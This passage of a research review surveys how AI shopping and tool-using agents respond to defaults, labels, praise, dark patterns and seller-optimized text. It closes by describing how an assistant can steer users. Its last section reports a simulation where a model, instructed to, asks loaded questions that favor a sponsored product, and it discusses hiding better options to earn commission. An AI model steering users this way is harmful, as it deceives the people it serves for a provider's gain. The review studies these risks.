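Many tests of models' values deliberately leave out neutral answers. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), for example, describes two states of the world, asks which the model would prefer, and tells models that aren't reasoning to respond with only "A" or "B". Forcing a choice makes it easier to rank a model's values, since a model that always answers "it depends" reveals no ranking. But it also hides the difference between a firm preference and an arbitrary choice. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several other models strongly favored one, apparently because of its position or label.

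*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) measured how much the permitted answers matter. It ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, for each of 24 models, once from abstract questions about which of two values matters more and once from the actions the models chose in 3,000 dilemmas. In some versions the models had to pick a side, while in others they could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When these extra answers were available, the models chose them for 48% to 100% of the abstract questions.

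The researchers then compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side in both tests. It rose to about 0.7 when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers. This makes sense if those answers removed comparisons on which the model had no real preference.

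But when neutral answers were available in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, and some models gave so many that few decisions remained to rank, so the drop doesn't show that the models act against their stated values. The same model can look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers the test allows.

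Models can answer freely instead of choosing from a fixed list, but it is unclear how this changes the results. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites earlier work in which models gave substantively different answers to a political questionnaire when they had to use its four-point scale. *GYROval* (2026) reviews several such comparisons with conflicting results. In one, models' survey answers looked close to random after the researchers corrected for order and labels. In another, cultural differences became stronger when models could answer freely, and a third found the two formats fairly consistent. Free answers also need to be interpreted, often by another language model, which can introduce errors.

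Adding a middle answer such as "maybe" doesn't solve the problem. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* points out that such an answer can be ambiguous and is not the same as declining to answer. *Think Again!* (2025) includes a separate option for refusing.

A forced-choice score is most useful for predicting what a model will do when software forces the same choice on it, and is weaker evidence of what the model would tell a user who asks an open question. Suppose a test finds that a model picks privacy over creativity 60% of the time. The model may lean toward privacy in most situations, or it may answer "it depends" 95% of the time when the test allows that answer. To tell which, a reader needs to know how often the model chose a neutral answer when one was available, and whether its choices stayed the same when the options were reordered.

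## Why models respond to presentation, and whether more reasoning protects them

People follow defaults and endorsements partly because comparing options takes time and attention. A language model doesn't get tired or bored, so this explanation doesn't easily apply to it. Cherep and colleagues point out that their shopping agents showed human-like biases without the mental limits that psychologists use to explain them. They suspect that the training data and what training rewards cause these biases. An agent might also follow a nudge because the user's request leaves the choice open, or because it treats a default or an endorsement as advice. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things.

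### Habits from training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In fine-tuning, developers then train it on examples of good answers, and often on people's ratings of its answers. If models pick up their biases from the human text in pretraining, those biases should run in the same direction as people's, and models with the same pretraining should have similar biases even if their fine-tuning differs.

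In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested the second prediction by swapping fine-tuning data between two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They scored each version on 32 biases by comparing how it answered a neutral prompt and a loaded one. In the anchoring test, the neutral prompt asks a manager how much to allocate to some purpose, and the loaded one first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the loaded prompt shifted the answers in the direction it usually shifts people's. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar scores than models that shared only their fine-tuning data.

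Fine-tuning still had large effects. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. On valid arguments, both models scored close to zero before fine-tuning. T5's original fine-tuning raised its score to 0.50, while OLMo's lowered its score to −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues think pretraining creates a tendency that fine-tuning brings out or changes. Their models are small by current standards, and the fine-tuning data they swapped consisted of examples of good answers, not human ratings.

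Training on human ratings is the main suspected cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. *CogBias* (2026) cites research that traces sycophancy to this training. A model that has learned to agree with users might also go along with a shop's recommendation, but none of these studies tested that directly. If it does, a default that sounds like an instruction should have a stronger effect. In the experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, "The system suggests" had a stronger effect than a neutral sentence in the common-pool game but a weaker one in the public-account game.

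The prediction that models' biases run in the same direction as people's has done worse. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Only anchoring ran in the human direction. Changing between gain and loss wording moved all seven models the opposite way from people, with an average score of −0.34. Yet the disease problem had moved six other models in the human direction. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have overcorrected some biases and reversed them, though the study can't confirm this. These biases may well start in human text, but that text doesn't predict which way a particular model will lean.

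### Requests that leave the choice open

An agent that has to buy "the best product" must decide what "best" means. If nudges work by supplying that meaning, telling the agent what the user cares about should weaken them. Cherep and colleagues tested this by giving six models a short description of the user. When the description said the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the nudges lost nearly all their effect and occasionally backfired. When it said the user highly valued such recommendations, the agents almost always bought the nudged product and mostly stopped responding to price and ratings.

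Those descriptions specify how the agent should treat an endorsement, so they mainly show that it can follow instructions. The descriptions about price and ratings are a better test because they don't mention endorsements. They also largely suppressed the competing influences. But the effect of a stated preference was closer to all-or-nothing than gradual, so an agent that learns its user is on a tight budget may give up a lot of quality to save a little money.

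*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) found that agents given no stated value often took a generic option, usually the first on the screen. A value such as frugality moved many of them toward discounted products. But they tended to stop searching once they found a product they could justify, and they took fewer steps when the page had discount or best-seller badges. A badge may therefore work partly by giving the agent a reason to stop looking.

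Vague requests can't fully explain why models respond to presentation. The basket game has an exact goal, to earn points, and many models still followed random suggestions far more often than people did.

### Why following a nudge can be reasonable

The strongest objection to calling any of this a bias comes from research on people. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2006) found in four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving that defaults work partly because they reveal what policymakers think people should do. A later replication with 602 Americans, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, supported this. Participants who were more willing to donate their organs were also more likely to want enrollment as the default, so a default can be a clue to the views of whoever set it. Participants also inferred those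 views from the default. They inferred more from automatic enrollment than from a default of not enrolling, which they treated as closer to no default.

A model that reads a default as advice may be doing the same thing. The case is even stronger when the options are otherwise equal. Suppose that out of every 100 pairs of similar products, the better product has the best-seller label in 55. A shopper who always buys the labeled product gets the better one 55% of the time. A shopper who buys it only 55% of the time gets the better one in

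$$0.55 \times 0.55 + 0.45 \times 0.45 = 50.5\%$$

of cases, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Weak evidence is enough to justify choosing the labeled product every time if nothing else separates the two. A choice rate near 100% between equal products therefore can't show that a model is gullible. It takes a cost, such as a higher price or a worse rating, to find out whether the model gives the label too much weight.

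How far to trust a default also depends on who set it. An employer choosing a default pension plan may want its staff to retire comfortably, but a website that pre-ticks travel insurance is trying to sell it. None of the experiments here directly tested whether models consider this, for example by telling some agents that the default was random, or that the seller had set it, and seeing whether they still followed it. There is some indirect evidence that models consider the source, since GPT-4o gave far more weight to coffee experts than to audio experts when buying a coffee machine.

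Following a nudge can be sensible, but some models' responses are often too strong, or too dependent on irrelevant wording, for that to be the full explanation. In the basket game, some older models often swapped a basket they had already chosen for a worse one suggested at random. GPT-4o would pay 22% more for headphones when the same return rate was presented as the share of buyers who kept them. And when Montero-Porras and colleagues changed "pre-selected for you" to "has been pre-filled", GPT-5.4 became far more likely to keep a number that fits no strategy, though the new wording seems to add no information.

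### Reasoning on and off in a grocery shop

If the problem is hasty judgment, letting a model reason for longer should help. The largest test of this used a simulated grocery shop that Halimeh and colleagues adapted from a 2021 experiment on people. They ran 3,600 agents, 600 for each of six models, with reasoning off for half and set to high for the rest. A third of the agents saw a plain shop, a third saw one product in each pair already selected, and a third saw one product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Each agent bought six items, for a total of 21,600 purchases.

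The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the purchases. It gives each situation a score $x$:

$$x = -0.02 + 2.48D + 3.32S - 0.05R - 0.63DR + 0.59SR$$

$D$ is 1 if there was a default, $S$ is 1 if there was a satisfaction label, and $R$ is 1 if reasoning was high. Otherwise each is 0. For a typical agent, the chance of buying the nudged product is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

With a default and no reasoning, the agent kept the preselected product 92% of the time ($x = 2.46$). High reasoning lowered this to 86% ($x = 1.78$), but it raised the share of choices going to the product with the satisfaction label from 96% to 98%. In the plain shop, reasoning made no detectable difference.

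Halimeh and colleagues write that reasoning cut susceptibility to defaults by about half and raised susceptibility to the label by about 70%. Those figures are changes in odds, which can be large when a probability is near 100% even if behavior hardly changes. In actual purchases, the changes are about 6 and 2 percentage points, respectively.

The average also hides large differences between models. The first model from each company is the one the researchers call its flagship, and the second is a smaller variant:

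| Model | Kept the default, reasoning off → high | Followed the label, reasoning off → high |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% → 73% | 99.7% → 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 89% → 88% | 91% → 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% → 48% | 98% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% → 88% | 83% → 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% → 99% | 97% → nearly 100% |

(The label figures for the two Gemini models come from putting their coefficients into the formula above.)

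High reasoning multiplied the odds of keeping a default by 0.39 for the flagships and 0.77 for the smaller models. It multiplied the smaller models' odds of following the label by 2.09 and had no clear effect on the flagships' odds. Halimeh and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and call it tentative, which seems right. Gemini 3.5 Flash alone accounts for almost two-thirds of the combined fall in default-following, while reasoning barely changed the behavior of Claude Sonnet 4.6, another flagship. The flagships also followed the label at least 98% of the time without reasoning, so their rate could hardly rise.

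### Fast and slow thinking

Halimeh and colleagues interpret their results using dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). On this view, a default acts through automatic thinking, because keeping it takes no thought, while a satisfaction label works only if the chooser considers its meaning. Treating the reasoning setting as a stand-in for deliberate thought, they predicted that it would weaken the default's effect and strengthen the label's. Both predictions held on average. They also tested the setting on a task that takes people deliberate effort, counting letters in words such as "waspbewwy", and accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3%.

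The researchers claim only that the models' behavior resembles the theory, not that models have two systems. Even as a description, the analogy has problems. The label also differs from the default because it contains information about the product. Anything that helps a model use information well should make it rely more on the label and less on the default. If so, the rise from 96% to 98% isn't a new weakness. Someone choosing between two similar cartons of milk has good reason to take the one that satisfied more customers, assuming the label is true.

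The agents with reasoning off don't fit very well either. If they were using something like System 1, the default should have been the stronger nudge, but on average they followed the label more often (96%) than the default (92%). The human evidence is also weak. In the original experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking differed only slightly and inconsistently from everyone else in how they responded to these nudges.

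*Nudging Decision Models* gives the analogy its best support. It reports a version of the same shop with Jev and two similar models, none of which generates text before choosing. All three followed the default more than the label:

| Model | Plain shop | Default | Satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 47–49% | | |
| Jev (TypeSafe AI) | | 99.9% | 82% |
| Decision-1 (Microsoft) | | 97.5% | 75% |
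| d1 (Liquid AI) | | 99.4% | 96% |

This is what the theory predicts for choosers that never deliberate. But ordinary language models with reasoning off showed the opposite order on average, so a lack of reasoning can't determine which nudge is stronger. The task instructions and software also differed slightly between the two studies. For now, the analogy describes part of the pattern but doesn't explain it. A better test would use a preselected product with a stated reason, and a label that prompts thought but contains no useful information for the buyer.

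### Where more thinking helps

If the analogy with slow thinking held more generally, biases should shrink as models think for longer. Kraishan tested this by comparing reasoning models with versions that don't reason, and by limiting the reasoning models to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text) of thinking. The reasoning models were no less biased. Their bias scores were on average 0.03 further from zero, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. No model's bias reliably shrank as it used more tokens.

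The experiment varied the amount of reasoning far less than its token limits suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 tokens when it could have used 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit.

Reasoning clearly helps in some cases. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models keep an earlier conclusion after reading evidence against it. With extended thinking, Qwen3-32B showed almost no such bias on one of the two kinds of problem, and it stuck to outdated answers less than any other model on both. Wording options as gains or losses also had almost no effect on reasoning models when they chose between gambles, though it did affect their advice about careers or operations.

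The difference may again be that some answers can be checked. A model can test a rule against new evidence, just as it can work out a gamble's expected payoff. But no calculation can determine exactly how much a manager should allocate to a project, so thinking for longer may only produce a longer argument for a number near the anchor. This is an inference from a handful of dissimilar experiments, and nobody has tested it directly.

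The basket game mostly fits, because a player can work out which information is worth buying. The reasoning models GPT-5 and o3 responded to nudges about as much as people did, but o3 Mini, which also reasons, accepted every default. Cherep and colleagues conclude that reasoning models don't consistently restore human-like sensitivity. Asking ordinary models to think step by step didn't reliably help either. Reasoning agents could also cost 30 to 100 times as much to run as standard ones, according to the researchers' estimate reported in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026).

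### Whether stronger models are harder to steer

Stronger models aren't harder to steer in every way. The shopping experiments by Cherep and colleagues included larger and smaller versions of three generations of OpenAI models. With equal ratings and prices, these were the effects of viewing order and of an added sentence, in percentage points:

| Model | Size of order effect | Effect of added sentence |
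|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.6 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 34.9 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 92.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 43.9 | 11.7 |

In every generation, the larger model was less affected by order and more affected by the sentence. This is partly arithmetic, because a strong order effect leaves few choices for a sentence to change. But the models split similarly in the grocery shop, where a default multiplied the smaller models' odds of buying a product by about 16 and the flagships' by about 5. The satisfaction label multiplied the smaller models' odds by about 18 and the flagships' by more than 100, although the last figure is imprecise because Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the label every time.

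Larger models seem to be influenced less by an option's position or whether it is preselected, and more by its description. This is an improvement when the description is accurate, but less of one when the seller can write anything.

Resistance to defaults hasn't improved steadily either. Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted defaults about as often as people did in the basket game, but the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 90% of the preselected items in the grocery shop, even with high reasoning. The tasks are too different to show that the newer model is worse, and none of these experiments included the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026. In the most recent results, from November, Jev, Decision-1 and d1 kept almost every default. They were also 60 to 280 times cheaper to run than the language models in the grocery shop, so companies have a good reason to use them anyway.

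## How sellers and tool makers adapt what AI agents see

Once AI agents make purchases, sellers can profit by learning what the agents tend to choose and writing product descriptions to match. Sellers have long written for shoppers and search engines, but agents are easier to write for. The same model may shop for many people, so wording that works on it once will often work again. A seller can also test draft descriptions on the model hundreds of times before publishing one. Anyone who controls a web page or the description of a software tool has the same incentive.

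### One round of edits

Allouah and colleagues tested how much a seller could gain by rewriting a product's description in their mock store of eight products. They recorded what an AI agent bought over 200 visits, shuffling the products each time. Then they picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. A second model, acting as the seller's assistant, received a screenshot of the store, the product's features and each competitor's share of sales. It could change only that product's description and was told not to invent features or use irrelevant keywords. The researchers then repeated the 200 visits with the new description and the same shuffles.

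The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But in 18 of the 24 combinations of agent and product category, the new description made no significant difference. In the other six, it added between 9 and 24 points, including 21.8 for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 for an iPhone cover with Gemini. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 tests, so it can't easily explain six.

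Each agent bought one product per visit, so a seller could gain sales only by taking them from competitors. Allouah and colleagues changed only one description at a time and did not test what happens when all sellers revise theirs. They also tried only one round of edits, and a seller who kept revising might gain more. But the advantage might not last, because a model update in the same store substantially changed which products the agent bought.

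### Measuring influence in bits

The mock store shows that sellers could write for agents. Frey and Ethayarajh looked for signs that sellers already do. They call a change in presentation a "mecha-nudge" if it systematically influences AI agents without making the page materially worse for people. A seller can produce one without thinking about AI, for example by copying a successful rival's phrasing.

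Usable information measures how much a text helps a particular kind of reader predict something. Encrypting a sentence preserves its content, but a reader without the key can't use it. Likewise, a listing can contain information that people can use and a model can't, or the reverse.

Suppose an agent selects half of all listings and passes over the rest, and a second model has to predict its decisions. For one listing, the usable information in bits is

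$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{agent's actual decision, after reading the listing})}{P(\text{agent's actual decision, without reading it})}$$

The second model assigns both probabilities. Without the listing, it can only give each decision 50%. If reading the listing raises the probability of the correct decision to 80%, the listing supplies $\log_2(0.8/0.5) = 0.68$ bits. The maximum is 1 bit, which the listing supplies if it makes the model certain of the correct decision. If the listing misleads the model into giving the correct decision only 20%, the figure is −1.32 bits. The average over many listings measures how well their text predicts what the agent will do.

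### Six million Etsy listings

Frey and Ethayarajh applied this measure to Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. Their data included about 1.06 million listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 5 million from after it. They sampled listings from each period and had GPT-5-mini play the agent. It read each title and description and answered "select" or "pass", with instructions to be very selective. The researchers kept equal numbers of "select" and "pass" decisions, then trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to predict those decisions with and without the listing's text.

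Usable information averaged 0.645 bits before ChatGPT's release and 0.788 after it. The maximum is 1 bit, so the rise of 0.143 was about 40% of the largest rise possible. That increase is roughly equivalent to the predicting model's probability for the correct decision going from 78% to 86%.

The timing is consistent with sellers adapting to AI. The measure was nearly flat from 2019 until the release, then jumped by 0.11 bits in the first half of 2023. A year later, half of that gain was gone. It climbed again after October 2024, when ChatGPT became able to search live listings, and reached its highest level in the first half of 2025.

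Frey and Ethayarajh also tested other explanations for the rise. They found no change in drug labels, whose wording follows government templates, though a general drift in how people write should appear in other texts too. AI-assisted writing doesn't seem to explain the rise either, since having GPT-5-mini rewrite listings from before ChatGPT raised usable information by only 0.019 bits. The main result also held with different models in both roles.

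For people, the newer listings contained 0.015 fewer bits of information, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This measurement is less direct, because participants had to estimate how well someone else could predict their choices from the listing. Still, it gives no sign that the listings became noticeably worse for people.

### What the Etsy data leave open

These data are observational, so they can't show that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers meant to influence AI, and Frey and Ethayarajh claim neither. The researchers also didn't observe ChatGPT choosing products for real customers. They used a January 2026 version of GPT-5-mini as a substitute, even to judge listings from 2019. They couldn't train GPT-5-mini, so they then used Llama as a substitute for it.

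It is also hard to tell whether sellers began describing their goods differently or began selling different goods. The rewriting test adds to the doubt, because GPT-5-mini was told to make the old listings attract more clicks and sales, yet its versions were hardly more predictable. Human sellers may have found something by trial and error that the rewriting missed, but the measure would also have risen if Etsy had filled up with generic products that are easy to reject. The rise was still 0.117 bits after accounting for price, ratings, reviews and discounts, but none of these describes what the product is.

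More usable information makes the agent's decision easier to predict, but it doesn't necessarily increase sales, because the agent may decide to reject the listing. The word "junk", for example, made decisions more predictable mostly because the agent rejected listings that contained it.

GPT-5-mini even appears to have selected a smaller share of the newer listings, judging by the sample sizes. Keeping equal numbers of each decision left about 154,000 of 500,000 older listings and 45,000 of 500,000 newer ones. The rarer decision therefore made up about 15% of the older listings and 4.5% of the newer ones. That decision was probably "select", since the agent was told to be very selective.

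Frey and Ethayarajh had no sales figures, so they used the number of reviews as a rough substitute. Among newer listings that an agent would select, each extra bit was associated with 82% more reviews. The figure fell to 15.5% when they compared listings from the same seller and adjusted for age. At that rate, the average rise of 0.143 bits would correspond to about 2% more reviews.

### Descriptions of tools

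Agents also choose between software tools, programs they can call to check the weather, send an email or search a database. Many agents find tools in public directories, where providers write the descriptions of their own tools. When several tools could do the job, the model typically sees only each tool's name, description and required inputs.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two copies of the same tool and edited the description of one. They ran every test with the tools in both orders, because GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B strongly favored the first tool when the descriptions were identical. With one added sentence, both models used the edited copy more than seven times as often as the original. A combination of edits raised this to more than eleven times.

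These effects varied between models. Mentioning a well-known company or person increased GPT-4.1's use of a tool by 9% to 44%, but hardly affected Qwen. Across ten models, a tool with the combined edits was used only about three times as much as the original. The strongest single type of edit increased use to about eleven times the original, but that type includes sentences telling the model when to call the tool. Such sentences are closer to prompt injection than to a nudge because they concern the agent's job, not only the product.

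Without such edits, models still favor some tools over others that do the same thing. In *BIASBUSTERS* (2025), Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues gave seven models 1,000 requests, each with five real tools that could handle it. Each tool took a turn in first place. If the model picks tool $i$ with probability $P_i$, the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{5}\right|$$

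A model that picks one tool 60% of the time and the other four 10% each has a $\delta$ of 0.4, so 40% of its choices would have to move to make the split even. The averages ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the models favored the same tools, so if one model favors a provider, others may too.

The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the user's request. This is mostly reassuring, though it also rewards providers who anticipate users' phrasing. A linear model that included this match and six other features, such as length and readability, still explained less than 40% of the variation in popularity. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools often changed the AI models' choices, but not always in the expected direction.

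A provider may also gain an advantage before the agent reads any description if its tool appears often in the model's training data. Blankenstein and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-8B extra training on text full of details about one tool. That tool's share of choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, although the other tools in its group still received most of the choices.

### Praise without information

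Blankenstein and colleagues found that promotional wording had little consistent influence on which tools models chose, but Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found a large effect. Both findings can be right, because praise has more influence when the options are otherwise alike. Blankenstein and colleagues compared real tools whose descriptions differed in many ways, while Wang kept the useful parts of the descriptions the same and added praise to one description.

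The praise Wang tested contained no checkable facts. Combining four kinds of praise raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 Nano chose a tool from 53% to 96%, and the rate for GPT-5.4 Mini from 47% to 90%. A precise technical specification was clearly less effective than the combined praise with Nano, and no more effective with Mini. In an earlier, less controlled experiment, all five models favored sales copy over a neutral description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the sales copy 68% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 95%. Adding invented statistics and endorsements to the copy made almost no difference.

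Preferring the praised tool does no harm if both tools work equally well, so Wang also praised tools that couldn't do the job. Neither model ever picked a tool that lacked the necessary region or language. They did worse when the problem was a number. These are the results for GPT-5.4 Nano:

| Task | Inadequate tool's limit | Picked without praise | Picked with praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 50% | 80% |
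| Find 15 sources | 5 results | 8% | 68% |
| Book a meeting for 40 people | 5 people | 5% | 35% |
| Email 120 people | 3 people | 0% | 20% |

The other tool in each pair had a sufficient limit, and both descriptions stated the tools' limits. GPT-5.4 Mini made fewer of these mistakes. On the two tasks it attempted, finding sources and booking a meeting, praise raised the rate at which it chose the inadequate tool from 0% to 21% on average. All its mistakes were in finding sources. Both models are small, and Wang did not repeat this test with the strongest current ones.

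### Why everyone ends up adding praise

Wang uses a simple model from game theory to explain why providers would keep adding praise even if it helped none of them in the end. Suppose two equally good tools each get half of an agent's calls, and praise multiplies a tool's odds of being chosen by $\kappa$. If only one provider adds praise, its share of calls rises by

$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + 1} - \frac{1}{2}$$

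For GPT-5.4 Nano, $\kappa$ is about 23, so adding praise raises the provider's share from 50% to 96%. Its rival can then go from 4% back to 50% by adding praise too. Each provider therefore gains 46 points by adding praise, whatever the other does. But once both have done so, each is back at 50% and has paid for the copy. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side's best move leaves both worse off than if neither had made it.

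With Nano, adding praise remains a provider's best move unless it costs more than 92% of what the provider earns from half of the calls. With Mini, where $\kappa$ is about 10, the threshold is 82%. Writing a few sentences costs almost nothing, so providers have little reason to stop on their own. The model assumes that the agent responds to praise just as strongly once every tool has it, and it leaves out reputation. A provider whose tool keeps failing might lose customers if somebody notices the failures and changes which tools the agent can use.

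Rewriting tool descriptions would sometimes benefit users. Wang cites a survey of 856 tools in which 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one quality problem, and fixing a vague description helps agents choose well. But in Wang's experiments, praise was at least as effective as a useful fact at getting a tool chosen, even though it gives the agent no basis for choosing.

### Deceptive pages

Agents also encounter pages that companies designed to mislead people. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used 16 such designs, including advertisements that look like search results, countdown timers and confusingly worded checkboxes.

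*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) measured how often dark patterns succeed against agents, using 600 tasks on artificial websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. One task might be to buy a bouquet for under $30 on a page that has already selected premium shipping. An agent could always avoid the trap and still finish the task. The researchers counted a dark pattern as successful if the agent ended up with the unwanted result, whether or not it also completed the task.

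The dark patterns on the artificial sites succeeded against agents in 60% to 79% of attempts, depending on the agent, and against people in 31%. When Cuvin and colleagues removed the deceptive elements, every agent completed at least 98% of the tasks and none produced the unwanted result. The failures were therefore caused by the deceptive elements rather than by an inability to do the tasks.

The table shows how often each type succeeded on the artificial sites:

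| Type of dark pattern | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding extras or fees without asking | 63% | 71% | 86% | 50% | 55% |
| False urgency | 77% | 88% | 50% | 50% | 23% |
| Confusing wording or buttons | 51% | 54% | 47% | 56% | 23% |
| Misleading signs of popularity | 89% | 93% | 94% | 60% | 18% |
| Making the user's choice laborious | 96% | 95% | 92% | 86% | 44% |
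| Demanding an unnecessary step | 65% | 67% | 46% | 67% | 34% |

Agents and people differ most in how they respond to popularity claims. People have seen many dubious claims about how many other shoppers are looking at a product, and may have learned to ignore them. Cuvin and colleagues suspect that agents are vulnerable because their training makes them so ready to follow instructions.

The artificial sites may exaggerate the gap. During development, an AI agent attempted each task and the system used the result to make the deception harder to avoid, so the final pages may be especially good at fooling agents. But the gap was also large on copies of real sites, where dark patterns worked on agents 55% to 71% of the time and on people 33% of the time.

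Cuvin and colleagues' main comparison gives little support to their conclusion that larger models and models that reason more are easier to manipulate. Dark patterns succeeded less often against GPT-5 (71%) than against the older GPT-4o (79%), and about as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. They succeeded least often against the reasoning model o3 on its low setting, though o3 used different browsing software from the GPT and Gemini agents.

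A page can also steer an agent without deceiving it. In *Nudging Our Future*, Shulman (2025) had OpenAI's Operator, an early browsing agent, buy pencils in a mock shop. Putting a "Buy Now" button on one pencil nearly tripled the odds that Operator chose it. The button makes the pencil quicker to buy without adding any information about it.

People have the least advantage over AI agents when sellers use preselected extras and hidden fees. These tricks worked on people 55% of the time, slightly more often than on o3. Someone who dislikes checking for pre-ticked boxes might reasonably leave that to o3, but the tricks worked 86% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.

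## How a model that builds the option set can steer a person

A model that presents options to a person acts as a choice architect, much as a seller does when it uses a page to influence an AI agent. The model asks what the person wants, searches for options, drops most of them, and orders and describes the rest. It then usually recommends one, and may buy it unless the person objects. The model, or the company behind it, has some control over the outcome at every stage. Some of that control depends on the person being biased or inattentive, but some works even on a person who perfectly compares the options shown.

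### Which questions the model asks

A shopping assistant can favor a product without ranking it any higher, by asking questions that bring out its strengths. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones, each rated out of 10 on three features. Two users care about the features to different degrees:

| Feature | Headphones A | Headphones B | Importance to first user | Importance to second user |
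|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 4 | 10 | 22% | 68% |
| Battery life | 6 | 6 | 10% | 10% |
| Third feature | 9 | 4 | 68% | 22% |

The assistant asks which matters more, comfort or battery life. Both users truthfully answer "comfort", so a recommender that has only this answer picks B for both. B is right for the second user, but the first user cares most about the feature the assistant never mentioned and would have been much better off with A.

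Li tested this in a simulation with no human subjects. GPT-6 Sol asked a simulated user one question, and the user answered honestly. A fresh session of the same model then recommended a product without knowing which one was sponsored. When the questioner had neutral instructions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of the 40 cases. The share stayed at 40% when the instructions said that the platform would profit from the sponsored product but that the questioner should remain helpful. It rose to 70% when they told the questioner to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's. Compared with neutral questioning, these last instructions made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none.

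When Li replaced the recommender with a simple statistical rule, the results were almost the same. The problem therefore lay in the lopsided question, and a more rational recommender would not have fixed it. But the simulation can't show how much real shoppers would lose, because Li invented the users' preferences. Li also found no sign that a model will ask loaded questions just because its operator would profit, but tested only one questioner and one mild instruction.

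This kind of steering is easy to miss. Another model reviewed 20 of the loaded conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with what the user had said, including five that left the user noticeably worse off. The problem showed up only in its scores for whether the question had covered the important differences between the products.

### What it finds

The next stage is the search. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) points out that some shopping sites charge sellers a share of the price, so they earn more when people buy a more expensive version of the same product. This gives them a reason to interpret a vague request as one for a more expensive version. Someone who suspects this might ask for a "cheap" coffee machine when a mid-priced one would do. But the site may expect this and adjust its interpretation in turn.

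A language model can also name products from memory rather than from a catalog. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) calls the result a "generated set" and notes that its members and their order may change when someone repeats the request. A user therefore can't tell whether the model rejected a missing brand or failed to recall it this time. Asking again may reveal a brand that the model left out by chance, but not one that it always leaves out.

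### What it leaves out

Suppose five products are worth 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 to a user after subtracting their prices, and the assistant's provider earns a commission only on the third. If the assistant shows all five, the user picks the first and the provider earns nothing. If it shows only the last three, the user picks the third and gets 8 instead of 10. The user has still chosen the best option on the list, and everything the assistant wrote about those options may be true.

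Changing the order or wording of the options couldn't steer a user who reads all five descriptions and compares them correctly. That user will pick the same product wherever it appears in the list, and whether the assistant says that 10% of buyers return it or that 90% keep it. Order and wording only affect people who skip some options or weigh the same facts differently depending on how they are worded.

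Omitting options can steer even a user who knows what the assistant is doing. Suppose the user could find the best product, worth 10, without the assistant, but the search would take effort worth 3. Searching would leave the user with 7, so accepting the shortlisted product worth 8 is still better. If the search took effort worth only 1, the user would get 9 by ignoring the shortlist. The effort of searching therefore limits how far an assistant can steer an informed user, but an uninformed user may not realize there is anything to search for.

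### Agenda control

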